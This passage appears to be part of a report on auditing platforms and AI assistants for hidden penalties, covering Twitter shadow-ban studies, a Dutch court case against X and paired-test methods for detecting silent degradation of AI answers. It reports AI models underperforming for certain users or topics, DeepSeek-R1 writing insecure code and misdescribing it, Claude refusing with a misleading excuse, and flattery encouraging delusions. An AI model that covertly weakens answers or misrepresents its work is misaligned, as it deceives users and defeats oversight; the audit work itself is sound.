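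Almost every profile with a ghost ban also had a suggestion ban and a search ban, but only 9 percent of those with a suggestion ban had a ghost ban. The researchers pointed out that Twitter might have been escalating its penalties for repeat offenders. However, they checked each profile only once, so they could not tell whether penalties grew over time.

### Were the bans a bug?

The crawl was partly a response to a dispute in July 2018 over Twitter's search box, which had stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans, including the congressmen Jim Jordan, Mark Meadows and Matt Gaetz. A spokesman told Fortune (2018) that Twitter did not shadow ban anyone, that the accounts still appeared in full searches, and that the company was already working on a change. Engadget's *Twitter again says it doesn't 'shadow ban'* (2018) reported the company's statement that the problem affected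 hundreds of thousands of accounts worldwide. Le Merrer and colleagues understood Twitter to be blaming a bug, and they turned that explanation into a testable hypothesis.

They reasoned that a bug would affect accounts at random, so every account should have the same chance of a ban. To estimate that chance, they picked active users by random account number. From each user, they followed recent replies and retweets to the people that user had interacted with, then to those people's contacts, and so on. The resulting 947 groups contained more than 400,000 profiles, and 2.34 percent of those profiles had a ban.

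The most extreme group, with 703 profiles, had about 319 banned members (45.4 percent). Random bans would have produced about 16. If a random bug had caused the bans, the probability of this result would be around 10⁻³¹⁵. Other large groups had far fewer bans than chance would produce. Overall, 9.3 percent of the contacts of banned accounts were also banned, about four times the general rate.

The researchers then tried an epidemic model, in which a few accounts receive a ban at random and can pass it to the accounts they interact with. It fitted best when 1.5 percent of accounts began with a ban and each had a 9.55 percent chance of passing it to any one contact. Results that were very improbable under the random model were much less improbable under this one.

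Bans clearly came in clusters, but this does not mean that they spread from one person to another. People who talk to each other often post about the same subjects, in the same language and at the same hours, so a rule aimed at any of those habits would affect whole circles of friends even if it used no data on who their friends were. The five most extreme groups together contain about 1,260 bans, roughly an eighth of all those in the random sample, assuming no profile belongs to more than one group.

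Clustering doesn't rule out a mistake either. Software faults often affect particular kinds of user, and a badly designed ranking rule can do the same. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler gave PolitiFact such an explanation for the missing Republicans in 2018. If extremist accounts retweeted Republicans more often than Democrats, an algorithm designed to detect trolls might group the Republicans with them. Benkler added that accounts such as Infowars and Alex Jones had escaped, which suggested errors in an imperfect system rather than a well-designed attack on conservatives. Le Merrer and colleagues refuted the idea that bans fell evenly on everyone, but their evidence is compatible with either a deliberate policy or a clumsy filter.

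Their other samples show the same pattern. Bans affected 0.50 percent of profiles around members of the French parliament, 0.74 percent around celebrities and 1.97 percent around suspected bots. These figures cover the networks around the chosen accounts as well as the accounts themselves. The random sample has its own bias, because it started only from accounts created before late 2015, and most of those the researchers first drew were inactive.

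### Which accounts had bans

Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2021), in *An audit of Twitter’s shadowban sanctions in the United States*, focused more on who received the bans than on whether the bans were random. They used shadowban.eu to check a sample of accounts spread across American counties in six rounds. They also checked for a milder restriction, reply downtiering, in which Twitter moves an account's replies behind a button marked "show more replies". Of 41,092 accounts, 6.2 percent had at least one restriction at least once.

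That figure is higher than those from the French crawl, but the two are not comparable because repeated checks catch temporary bans that a single check misses, and Jaidka and colleagues counted an extra kind of restriction. *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, a poster by Jaidka, Churina and colleagues, describes the design further. The team drew 30 users from each of 1,607 counties and ran five rounds between 12 June and 24 July 2020, then a sixth in June 2021.

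The journal version, *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023), covers about 25,000 accounts and describes shadow bans as rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadow banned, and verified accounts, whose identity Twitter had confirmed, were less likely. Twitter was also more likely to downtier replies from accounts that posted offensive tweets, or tweets about politics from either the left or the right.

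In the 2021 analysis, accounts that tweeted about politics were more likely to have their replies pushed down ("downtiered") but less likely to be missing from search suggestions. Bots showed roughly the reverse pattern, with more suggestion, search and ghost bans but less reply downtiering. An auditor who checked only search suggestions would have concluded that political accounts did slightly better than others and missed the penalty on their replies.

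According to the poster, using hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM was associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021. Twitter may have changed a rule, or different people may have been using the hashtags in 2021, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

Neither Twitter study could establish what triggers a ban, because both observed existing accounts, in which the possible triggers occur together. An account that looks like a bot may also post very often, repeat itself and attract complaints. AdFisher assigned its treatments at random, so a difference between groups had to come from the treatment. A feature that predicts bans may be a trigger, but confirming that takes an experiment that changes one feature at a time.

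### Ranking and denial

A platform that ranks posts by their likely interest to each reader will always show some posts to fewer people. When a user's posts suddenly reach fewer readers, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the platform penalized the user deliberately or ranked the posts lower because they were less interesting. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem* describes how widely people suspect such penalties, from Republican politicians on Twitter to Black Lives Matter activists on TikTok.

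In its 2018 denial, Twitter defined shadow banning very narrowly. The blog post quoted in ITPro's *Twitter* defined it as "deliberately" hiding a person's posts from everyone else without that person's knowledge. The company added that people could always see tweets from accounts they followed, though they might have to visit the profile to find them. By this definition, an account could vanish from search and suggestions without being shadow banned, because its followers could still reach it. The word "deliberately" made the denial even harder to refute, because searching from a second account cannot establish intent.

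Inforrm (2022), a British blog on media law, traced this narrow meaning to 2001 and found that Instagram and Facebook relied on it as well. When users reported lost visibility, platforms tended to blame technical glitches, dull content or chance. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, argued that reducing a post's reach should count as content moderation, as removing it does, even though platforms assign the two to different teams and defend them differently. This approach is more useful to an auditor because it starts from what happened to the post and leaves the company's motive for later.

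Denials can also make users doubt what they have seen. The communication scholar Kelley Cotter called this "black box gaslighting" in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, after interviewing 17 Instagram influencers and reading others' posts online. People tend to believe platforms because platforms know the most about their own algorithms, so outsiders have trouble making even correct criticism seem credible. *Platform gaslighting* extended the idea to Jewish creators who work against antisemitism, Palestinian human rights advocates and sex-positive creators. Interviews like these are good evidence of how denials affect people, but they cannot show whether a particular influencer was shadow banned, and some of the denials may have been true.

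Twitter's statements were still of some use to auditors, because outsiders could partly check the company's claim that the fault affected hundreds of thousands of accounts of all political views. Most users who complain that an AI service's answers have become worse don't get even a partly checkable claim.

### Artificial users and borrowed access

Sock puppets let an auditor change one thing at a time, but they are poor imitations of people. In the search study, real users' results differed measurably from those of new accounts, while giving test accounts a month of invented history changed nothing. When Hannák and colleagues examined the most personalised results, they found that most of the difference on Google came from location, even though their server had given everyone the same internet address. Google evidently had other information about where these people lived, and a newly created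 puppet would have had no past to provide it.

A platform may also recognise the puppets. Hannák and colleagues gave each account its own name and picture and opened its welcome emails to make it look genuine. Datta and colleagues ran all their browsers on one machine and acknowledged that Google might treat visitors differently once it noticed this. If puppets get different results, something about them caused the difference. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence, because the platform may treat everyone alike or may respond only to traits that the puppets lack.

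Audits that observe real accounts avoid the problem but need access to a great many of them. In April 2020, Le Merrer and colleagues used 86 machines to check around 100 profiles per second, and Twitter did nothing to slow them down. Jaidka and colleagues used shadowban.eu for the checks and Twitter's API for follower counts. Twitter ended free access to the API in 2023, so repeating the study would now cost more. The published figures describe Twitter in 2020 and 2021 and may not hold under its present owner.

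### What evidence from inside added

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, a few journalists received some of its internal messages and records. One of them wrote in Public that employees had kept secret blacklists that stopped certain tweets from trending and limited how widely particular people's posts spread. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor of medicine who had warned that covid lockdowns harmed children, was on a "Trends Blacklist".

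No outside test could have found Bhattacharya's entry on the trends blacklist. An account on that list can still appear in search, suggestions and replies, so all three checks in the French study could have found nothing wrong. The records also showed that the restriction was deliberate, which the outside audits had been unable to establish, since someone had to decide to put a name on the list. The article in Public contrasts this with Twitter's 2018 denial, but Bhattacharya's followers could still see his posts, so he was not shadow banned by Twitter's own definition. The denial could be accurate under that definition and still give most readers a false impression.

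The documents have serious gaps as evidence. The writer took part in the argument, and the claim that employees targeted tweets they disagreed with is an interpretation of their motives. A name on a list does not show how many readers the person lost. A few striking cases also cannot show how common the practice was or whether it affected one side of politics more. The outside surveys are better evidence on both questions.

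The clearest account of a single shadow ban comes from a Dutch small-claims case. Danny Mekić, a PhD candidate with a paid X account, published a newspaper article in October 2023 criticising a European proposal to scan private chats for images of child abuse, and also posted about the proposal on X. "Shortly afterwards I heard from other twitterers that they couldn't find me," he said in Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025). He wrote to X on 13 October to ask about a "search (suggestion) ban", wrote again two days later, and got an automatic reply.

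According to the judgment of the Court of Amsterdam (2024), a representative of X confirmed in January 2024, after Mekić had sued, that a post of 11 October had triggered a temporary restriction on his whole account. One of X's automated systems for detecting child sexual exploitation had apparently flagged the post, which was about the law against it. X reviewed the post, found that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction. The court held that X had broken its contract with Mekić and its duty under European law to give reasons. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) reports that Mekić also won the $1.87 he had claimed for the part of his subscription that he had paid for but not received.

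Mekić had identified the search restrictions within days because other people searched for him. It took three more months and a lawsuit for X to admit that it had also kept his posts out of the timelines of people who didn't follow him. That is much harder to notice, since nobody expects to see any particular stranger's post. X also named the post that had triggered the restriction.

X said a classifier error had removed Mekić from search, the same kind of mistake that Anthropic's safeguards make with harmless questions. An outsider could easily have suspected political censorship, because he disappeared from search days after publishing criticism of a surveillance law. An auditor could have tested X's explanation by posting the same words from new accounts, but only after guessing which post was responsible. Even then, the result might not have applied to Mekić, because X told him that its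 systems had safeguards for journalists and researchers. The explanation still rests on X's word, since the court accepted that the post was harmless but did not examine the system that had flagged it.

### A hidden post and a weakened answer

Leerssen points out that Mekić's case was relatively easy to prove because anyone can type a name into a search box. Platforms can also push a post lower in a recommendation feed without removing it, and the user may struggle to show that anything happened. Almost all the firm findings about shadow bans concern restrictions like Mekić's, which an auditor can check by looking for the post from a second account. The auditor knows what should be there, having written the post or seen it on the author's profile, and two people who run the same check will normally agree on the result.

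Search results are a little harder to audit. When Hannák and colleagues ran identical searches from two browsers with the same settings, they had to measure how much the two lists of links overlapped. The overlap was 0.998 on a scale where 1 means that every link matches, although the order of the links varied more. Because the choice of links varied so little, even one missing website could be informative.

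AI answers have no such stable background, since even identical accounts usually get different texts. Two texts may share few sentences and still be equally good, so counting the differences would hardly help to determine whether one is worse. An omission also leaves no visible gap in an answer, so the engineer with the slow program could not see that the assistant had left out one of the program's two faults.

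Audits of shadow banning could check whether an account was missing, which is a yes or no question. Detecting degraded answers requires someone to score the quality of each answer, and the scores depend on who gives them and what they count. A grader who rewards detail may give a short answer a low mark, while one who dislikes padding may give it a high one. Small losses of quality are also harder to detect than a missing account because the quality of a model's answers normally varies.

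An auditor of an AI system also lacks the original answer to compare against. Mekić knew what he had posted, so he knew what X was hiding. People usually ask an AI system a question because they don't know the answer, and only the provider could produce the reply they would have received without the trigger. To test for silent degradation, an auditor has to choose questions with known good answers, or get a comparison answer from an account or a wording that the trigger does not affect.

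## Building paired tests for an AI assistant

In a paired test, an auditor simultaneously sends two requests that differ in one feature, and repeats this until chance is an unlikely explanation for any difference between the answers. One request in each pair provides a comparison answer that an ordinary user never sees. The feature that varies determines what the auditor can learn, and five choices are useful.

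| Comparison | What differs | What a difference can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The account, with its plan, location, profile or past | Some users get worse answers | Accounts differ in more ways than the auditor chose |
| What is asked | The subject or stated purpose of the request | Some subjects or purposes get worse answers | The two requests may not be equally hard |
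| When | The date | The service has changed | Many things may have changed at once |
| Where | The app or the API | One route gives worse answers | The two routes may run different models |
| Which model | The service or a trusted copy of the model | The service does not give that model's normal answers | Companies rarely release copies of their best models |

Comparing accounts or subjects tests a suspected trigger directly. The other comparisons are better at detecting a difference than at identifying what triggered it.

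### Accounts, dates and trusted copies

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared three new ChatGPT accounts. Two had the memory feature on, and the researchers gave one the views of a Republican voter and the other those of a Democratic voter. The third had memory off. Because each persona had only one account, any quirk of that account would look like an effect of its politics. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) recruited real ChatGPT users, who pasted the same question into new chats on their own accounts. As in the Twitter surveys of shadow bans, it is hard to tell which feature of a real account caused the difference in answers.

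A date comparison needs a baseline, so the auditor has to start saving requests and answers before anyone complains. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) had a baseline because another project had tested GPT-5 through the API in August 2025, using conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and encouraging delusions outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one. In early October, the ratio was about the reverse under the same model name. GPT-4o's behaviour hardly changed between the two dates, so a fault in the test is less likely to explain the reversal.

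Averages can hide this kind of change. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a Canadian study of four chatbots, tested two successive Gemini models. The share of attempts that obtained harmful content changed little, from 58 to 62 percent. But successful attempts to obtain self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those involving the bullying of children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. An auditor should therefore report the results for each subject as well as the average.

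To compare an AI service with a trusted copy of its model, an auditor usually needs the model's weights to be public. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, ran DeepSeek on their own machines as well as through its API. The local copy gave partial or evasive replies to sensitive questions 15.2 percent more often, in relative terms, than the API did. Someone who had tested only the API might have blamed the company's servers for evasiveness that was already in the weights.

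### The app against the API

Researchers usually test models through the API, because a program can send thousands of requests that way, but most people use an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the two in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine sets of test questions through both routes to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On average, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On WinoGrande, a set of two-choice sentence puzzles, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94 percent through the API and 75 percent in the app.

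The app did not always do worse. GPT-5.3 Instant correctly answered 93.9 percent of a set of questions about social bias in the app and 91.5 percent through the API. Other studies also found differences in both directions. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app with GPT-4o, but somewhat less through the API with GPT-5. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), Pu, Chang and colleagues put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT. The app's answers were easier to read than the API's with GPT-5.3 but harder to read with GPT-5.4. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and found less hostility through the API, although the researchers had expected the app to be more restrained. An auditor who looks only for a worse app will miss cases where the API does worse, and a result for one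 model version may not hold for the next.

A gap between the routes may not be the effect of what the company adds to its app, as the Canadian audit shows. Steel and colleagues tried to get harmful content from ChatGPT in long conversations and succeeded in 62 percent of attempts through the API but only 38 percent in the app. From this gap, the app seemed to have extra protections that worked.

However, the app and the API ran different models. The researchers chose GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while their free app account received the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93 percent of the time and the more capable GPT-5.5 the other 7 percent. Some conversations began on GPT-5.5 and switched to the smaller model partway through. The lower figure could come from added protections, the different models or both, and Steel and colleagues state that they cannot separate these. They also reached the API through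 OpenRouter, a broker that may send requests to another company's servers. A separate model wrote new user messages for each conversation, so the app and the API did not receive the same words.

An auditor testing for silent degradation could easily make the same mistake. If the app had answered programming questions worse than the API, the auditor might have accused OpenAI of weakening answers about programming, when the free plan was running a smaller model for every subject. If users were not told about the smaller model, that might also count as silent degradation, but the trigger would be the user's plan rather than the subject of the question.

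To avoid this, the auditor should record the model name that the app reports for every reply, then test the same models through the API in the same proportions. This only partly solves the problem, because the name is the provider's own label. Wang and colleagues matched names as closely as they could and still could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same version. They also added published copies of the apps' hidden instructions to their API requests, but the typical absolute gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4.

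### Holding everything else constant

Memory is the hardest thing to control. If a chatbot draws on earlier conversations, the first questions in a test may affect its answers to later ones. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and chat history, opened a new chat for each question and gave each run a new browser profile. Pu and colleagues used ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which keeps a conversation out of memory. ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, did not offer Temporary Chat, so when they tested it they deleted each conversation as soon as they had saved it.

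Steel and colleagues warn that some products do not let users turn memory off. They searched their transcripts for any mention of an earlier conversation and found none, but memory can influence an answer without the model mentioning it. Using a new account for every conversation would prevent this, but companies demand phone verification and look for signs of automation, so an auditor can't open thousands of accounts. As a compromise, an auditor can use a few accounts, each with the same number of earlier chats on the same subjects.

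Sometimes the suspected trigger for worse answers is the user's history, such as a profile that mentions an AI company or a long earlier discussion about training models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates these two triggers by varying the profile and the preceding conversation independently, using the same 3,298 test items in each of 13 conditions. In one condition, a long technical conversation precedes the question but there is no profile. This matters because a long conversation can change an answer whatever its topic.

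Location and language can both change answers. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt and colleagues sent sensitive questions to 15 models through connections in 12 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash held back on German political statements about 74 percent more often when the request came from India than when it came from Brazil. Across the models, evasive or partial replies made up 14.3 percent of answers in German contexts and 24.9 percent in Zulu ones. The researchers could not tell whether this difference was deliberate or resulted from too little Zulu in the training data. All accounts in a test should therefore use the same language and network, unless the test is meant to measure the effect of language or location.

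The accounts also need the same subscription plan, since OpenAI now makes GPT-6 more concise for free users. Even accounts on the same plan may get different versions of the assistant, because providers run experiments to see how users respond to a change. Outsiders can't see which accounts are in which experimental group, but they can use several accounts and randomly assign them to the groups that their own test compares, as AdFisher did with its browsers.

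Time of day seems to have little effect on whether answers are correct. Wang and colleagues found that the hour of the request explained at most 0.11 percent of the variation in correctness after accounting for the question and the route. However, most of their questions had short answers, so the result does not rule out a service shortening its explanations when demand is high.

Small differences in how a request reaches the model can also spoil a comparison. One app turned long pasted text into a file attachment, so Wang and colleagues had their program type the prompts instead. They switched off web search where they could. Gemini's app did not allow this, so they asked the model not to search and included the same sentence in the API requests. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) began every request with the same sentence about being an expert, but the requests still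 differed slightly. The sentence went into the system prompt, the place for a developer's instructions, when they used the API, and into the user's message when they used the app. Models may give different weight to instructions in those two places.

### Control pairs, timing and order

Even with all of this controlled, identical requests will get different answers. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Instant the same 200 questions about social bias three times from each of three ChatGPT accounts with the same plan and settings. The accounts scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent. The differences could be due to chance, but an auditor who had put one of the higher-scoring accounts in one arm and the lowest in the other would have found a gap of about three points, nearly as large as the average gap between the API and the apps.

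A control pair, like the two identical female accounts in the Google search study, measures how large such accidental gaps are. In a comparison of prompts, it is the same prompt sent twice. Pu and colleagues found that answers from GPT-5.4's app and API to the same question had only 10.9 percent of their cited web pages in common. But two answers by the same route shared only 17 to 18 percent, so most of the mismatch was ordinary variation, and the route can account for only the remaining six or seven points. Without the control pair, the whole mismatch could be mistaken for strong evidence that the two routes search differently.

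Each arm needs its own control pair because one arm may vary more than the other. When GPT-5.4 Thinking answered a WinoGrande puzzle twice through the API, the two answers were both right or both wrong 95.9 percent of the time. In the app, the figure was 77.5 percent. An auditor who had measured chance variation only through the API would have greatly underestimated it in the app. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt and colleagues collected one answer per statement from the ChatGPT app and one from the API. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed 18 percent of the app's answers and 13 percent of the API's as moderated. The study used only 100 statements and did not repeat any, so it cannot show how much of that difference would disappear on a second try.

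Requests should be sent together because a service can change overnight, or within an hour. Wang and colleagues selected the model, opened a chat and entered the prompt in every session, then sent all the prompts within seconds once every session was ready. Pu and colleagues could not do this for ChatGPT Health, which they tested in August 2026, four months after the ordinary app and the API. They relied on OpenAI's release notes, which listed no update to the model between the two dates.

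The auditor should randomize the order of the tasks. Suppose a free account gets ten messages an hour on the best model and then drops to a smaller one. If the auditor always sends ten coursework questions followed by ten questions about work for a competitor, every competitor question will go to the smaller model. The control accounts will not reveal the problem, because both accounts in each arm will use up their messages at the same point. A random order spreads the smaller model's answers across both kinds of question.

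### Making two prompts equally hard

Paired prompts should contain the same task and differ only in one phrase that does not affect the correct answer. For example, an auditor who suspects that a service gives weaker help to people at AI companies might change only "for my job at a furniture shop" to "for my job at an AI company". The two phrases should be similar in length, appear in the same place, and imply the same level of skill.

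It is easy to overlook how skilled the user seems in each prompt. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) audits how six models' advice on stopping smoking varies with the person asking. It also reviews earlier evidence that models adjust their answers to a user's stated identity and expertise. A model may reasonably give a beginner a simpler answer. Changing a phrase can also change which system replies. Pu and colleagues manually selected ChatGPT Health for all 50 of their patients' questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about somebody else's health, so changing "I" to "my mother" might have been enough to switch the system.

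Before testing the suspected service, the auditor should send both versions to several models that have no known reason to react to the phrase, ideally from different developers. If those models also do worse with one version, the phrase probably makes the task harder or invites a different kind of answer. The auditor can then rewrite that pair or subtract the difference:

D = (Sₙ − Sₜ) − (Oₙ − Oₜ)

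Here *S* is the average score on the suspected service and *O* is the average on the other models, with *n* for the neutral version and *t* for the one containing the suspected trigger. If the service scores 8.1 out of 10 on the neutral version and 6.9 on the trigger version, and the other models score 7.4 and 7.1, then *D* is 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9 points. The auditor should choose the pairs before seeing the service's answers, because otherwise it is too easy to keep the pairs that support the suspicion.

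This works much less well when the trigger is part of the task. Anthropic's original limit on Fable 5 covered work such as spreading the training of a language model over many machines, and removing the training from that request would change the task. The nearest substitute might be a weather simulation that passes the same amount of data between the same number of machines. Other models may perform equally well on both, but the suspected model may have learned more about weather simulations. *D* cannot distinguish that from a hidden limit.

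An auditor can also try to disguise the task, for example by removing comments and renaming variables that mention language models. If the disguised version gets better answers, that is evidence of degradation, provided the disguise has not made the task easier. If both versions get the same answers, the auditor can conclude little, because the classifier may have recognised the code in both. The best comparison for Fable 5 would be its twin, Mythos 5, but only Anthropic's vetted partners can use it.

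### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Claude gives worse help with ordinary machine learning when the user works for a rival of Anthropic. The auditor writes a set of short training scripts, each with four planted faults. One script trains a model to recognise diseased leaves in photographs. It never clears the gradients from the previous step, uses the test photographs to set the brightness scale, raises the learning rate when it should lower it, and leaves a setting meant only for training switched on during testing. Claude has to find and fix every fault. Because the auditor planted the faults, they know what a complete answer contains.

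Each request begins with one of two sentences:

- "I am an experienced programmer, and this script is for a university course."
- "I am an experienced programmer, and this script is for an AI laboratory that competes with Anthropic."

The auditor opens four accounts on the same plan, turns memory off and randomly assigns two accounts to each sentence. The auditor runs the scripts in random order. For each script, all four accounts open a new chat, select the same model and send their requests within seconds of each other. Halfway through, the accounts swap sentences and the auditor switches to new scripts. Someone who does not know which sentence produced which answer then counts the faults found. The auditor also sends both versions of every script to several other companies' models. Those models may react to the name of a rival, so in half of these runs the auditor replaces "Anthropic"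 with the name of the model's own developer.

If Claude refuses a request or shows a notice that a weaker model is answering, the auditor counts that separately and leaves the script out of the quality comparison for all four accounts. Dropping it from only one arm would make the comparison unfair, because the refused scripts might be the hardest ones.

| Result | What it would suggest | What it would not show |
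|---|---|---|
| The two sentences get equally good answers, and the control pairs agree closely | Any effect of the rival sentence on these tasks is too small for this test to detect | That Claude never gives rivals worse help |
| The rival sentence gets worse answers before and after the swap, by more than the control pairs differ, and other models show no such gap | Something in that sentence leads to worse answers from Claude | Which part of the service is responsible, or whether anyone intended it |
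| Other models show a similar gap, even when the sentence does not name their developer | The sentence changes the task or the kind of answer that models in general give | A rule specific to Claude |
| The coursework sentence gets worse answers | Claude may be giving hints so that a student can learn | That Claude favours rivals |
| The two accounts in one arm differ as much as the arms do | Chance, a faulty account or an experiment by the provider | Anything about the two sentences |
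| The same two accounts do worse before and after the swap | Something about those accounts, perhaps an experiment or their earlier messages | That the rival sentence is enough by itself |
| Refusals or notices appear mainly with the rival sentence | An open restriction | Silent degradation |

The coursework sentence makes this test harder to interpret than necessary. If the assistant gives students hints and everyone else full solutions, a hidden penalty for rivals could offset that difference and make the two arms look equal. An auditor with enough accounts should add a third arm, in which the script is for a furniture company, and compare the rival arm with that one.

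A result of no difference also needs careful interpretation, because the test keeps the code and the model the same in every arm. A classifier that ignores the user's employer and reacts to the code would treat all the arms alike. So would a model that had lost the relevant skill in training, which is how Anthropic explained the complaints about Fable 5.2 in November 2026. To test that explanation, an auditor would have to compare Fable 5.2 with another model.

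## Scoring answers, and what audits have found

The auditor in the worked example planted four faults in each script, so they could score Claude's answers by counting the faults it fixed. Most questions people ask an AI system have no such answer key. To show that one set of answers is worse than another, an auditor can run any code in them, mark them against known answers, check them for missing facts, count their words or ask someone to judge them. Published audits have used all of these methods, and their findings depend a good deal on the method.

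### Running the code

Computer programs are the easiest answers to score, because they either pass a set of tests or fail. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) used programming puzzles to test whether two models wrote worse code for some people. Some prompts described the developer the model was assisting, for example as an Indian woman, and others gave no description. The researchers tried 18 descriptions, varying nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs.

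Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.54 percentage points fewer puzzles on average when the prompt described a person. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did 3.4 to 5.7 percent better, whichever person the prompt described. Because the gain appeared for every group, it probably came from having any description at all. An auditor checking whether a model treats groups differently should therefore compare its results under two descriptions, rather than under one description and none.

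A program can pass every test and still let strangers read a customer database, so Gupta and colleagues also ran automatic checks for security flaws. They found no systematic link between these flaws and the person described. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a link between security flaws and politically sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It used the published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the results.

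The company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. The plainest version described a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a customer (a financial institution, for example), a place (Tibet) or a group (the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans). These additions were irrelevant to the code. The company sent each model every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

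With nothing added to the prompt, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16 percent that Lawfare gives for a Western open model in the same test. The rate rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or 8.2 percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 vulnerable programs.

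That comparison adds both an industrial control system and Tibet. Code for factory equipment might be less secure wherever the factory is, so a control system in another country would have been a better comparison. The company also appears to have picked the largest of many increases, which tends to exaggerate an effect. However, the pattern doesn't rest on one example, because the company also found that code was significantly less secure when Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong were mentioned more generally.

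DeepSeek-R1 also openly refused 45 percent of the requests that mentioned the Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning. The insecure programs are closer to silent degradation. In one, written for a financial institution in Tibet, the model put passwords or similar secrets directly into the code, which was not valid in its programming language. The model still told the user that the program followed PayPal's best practices.

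This could happen without anyone at DeepSeek intending it. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. The association could then have spread to unrelated work, including code. When training on something narrow makes a model behave badly more widely, researchers call it emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code on purpose, but it did not test its own explanation. Even without political training, the model could have learned the association if the names appeared mostly in hostile or poorly written text in its training data.

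### Accuracy for different users

When a question has one right answer, an auditor can count how often each kind of user receives it. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara did this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They used 817 questions built around common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, all multiple choice. Before each question, they inserted a short biography that varied the user's education, country or command of English.

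On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy clearly fell for less educated users, while GPT-4's drops were small enough to be due to chance. Less educated non-native speakers got the worst results overall. Country mattered less among highly educated users. GPT-4 and Llama performed about equally well for Americans, Iranians and Chinese, although Claude did worse for Iranians.

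Claude also refused almost 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61 percent when there was no biography. In one refusal, it told the user that a question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It could answer the same questions for other people, so claiming that it couldn't answer confidently hid its ability to do so. An audit that recorded only "refused" would have missed this misleading explanation.

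Poole-Dayan and colleagues blame biases in the training data and in the human ratings that companies use to train models, although the word "targeted" in their title may suggest a decision by the companies. Raters with little expertise may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. Few people describe where they live before asking a science question, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

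Later studies used more natural signals and got less consistent results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers indicated the user's race with a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit note in the assistant's memory.

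On average, answers to Black and White users were almost the same when names or earlier conversations signalled race, but often differed when dialects or explicit notes did. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. The researchers also measured how each signal shifted the answers from those given without it. The correlation between these shifts was about 0.98 for Black and White users with the same kind of signal, and about 0.66 for different kinds of signal within one group. How a user's race was signalled therefore affected the answers more than the race itself, and an auditor who used only names would have reached a different conclusion from one who used only dialect.

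*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a similar split in two small open models asked to complete sentences on sensitive subjects. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals, whereas writing the instruction in African American English nearly eliminated them. The dialect prompts also produced answers closer to the reference text, which was the original Wikipedia sentence. This is a weak measure of quality because an answer that makes the same point in different words scores lower. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that signals about the user raised some scores and lowered others, sometimes for the same group on the same questions.

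The newer studies do not consistently show the penalty for disadvantaged users reported in 2024, but they do not refute it, since none of them repeats the original test on a current leading model. Accuracy scores can also miss differences in emphasis, because two answers can both be entirely accurate and still begin with different topics. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) found that one model began its answer to a question about security at the US-Mexico border with enforcement for some users and with geography for others. The users who read about enforcement first had an average age of 39, compared with 21 for the rest.

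### Checking for missing facts

To score an omission, an auditor needs a list of what a good answer should contain. Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether it is safe to add ibuprofen for back pain. The auditor lists the expected facts, weights each by importance and marks which ones each answer states.

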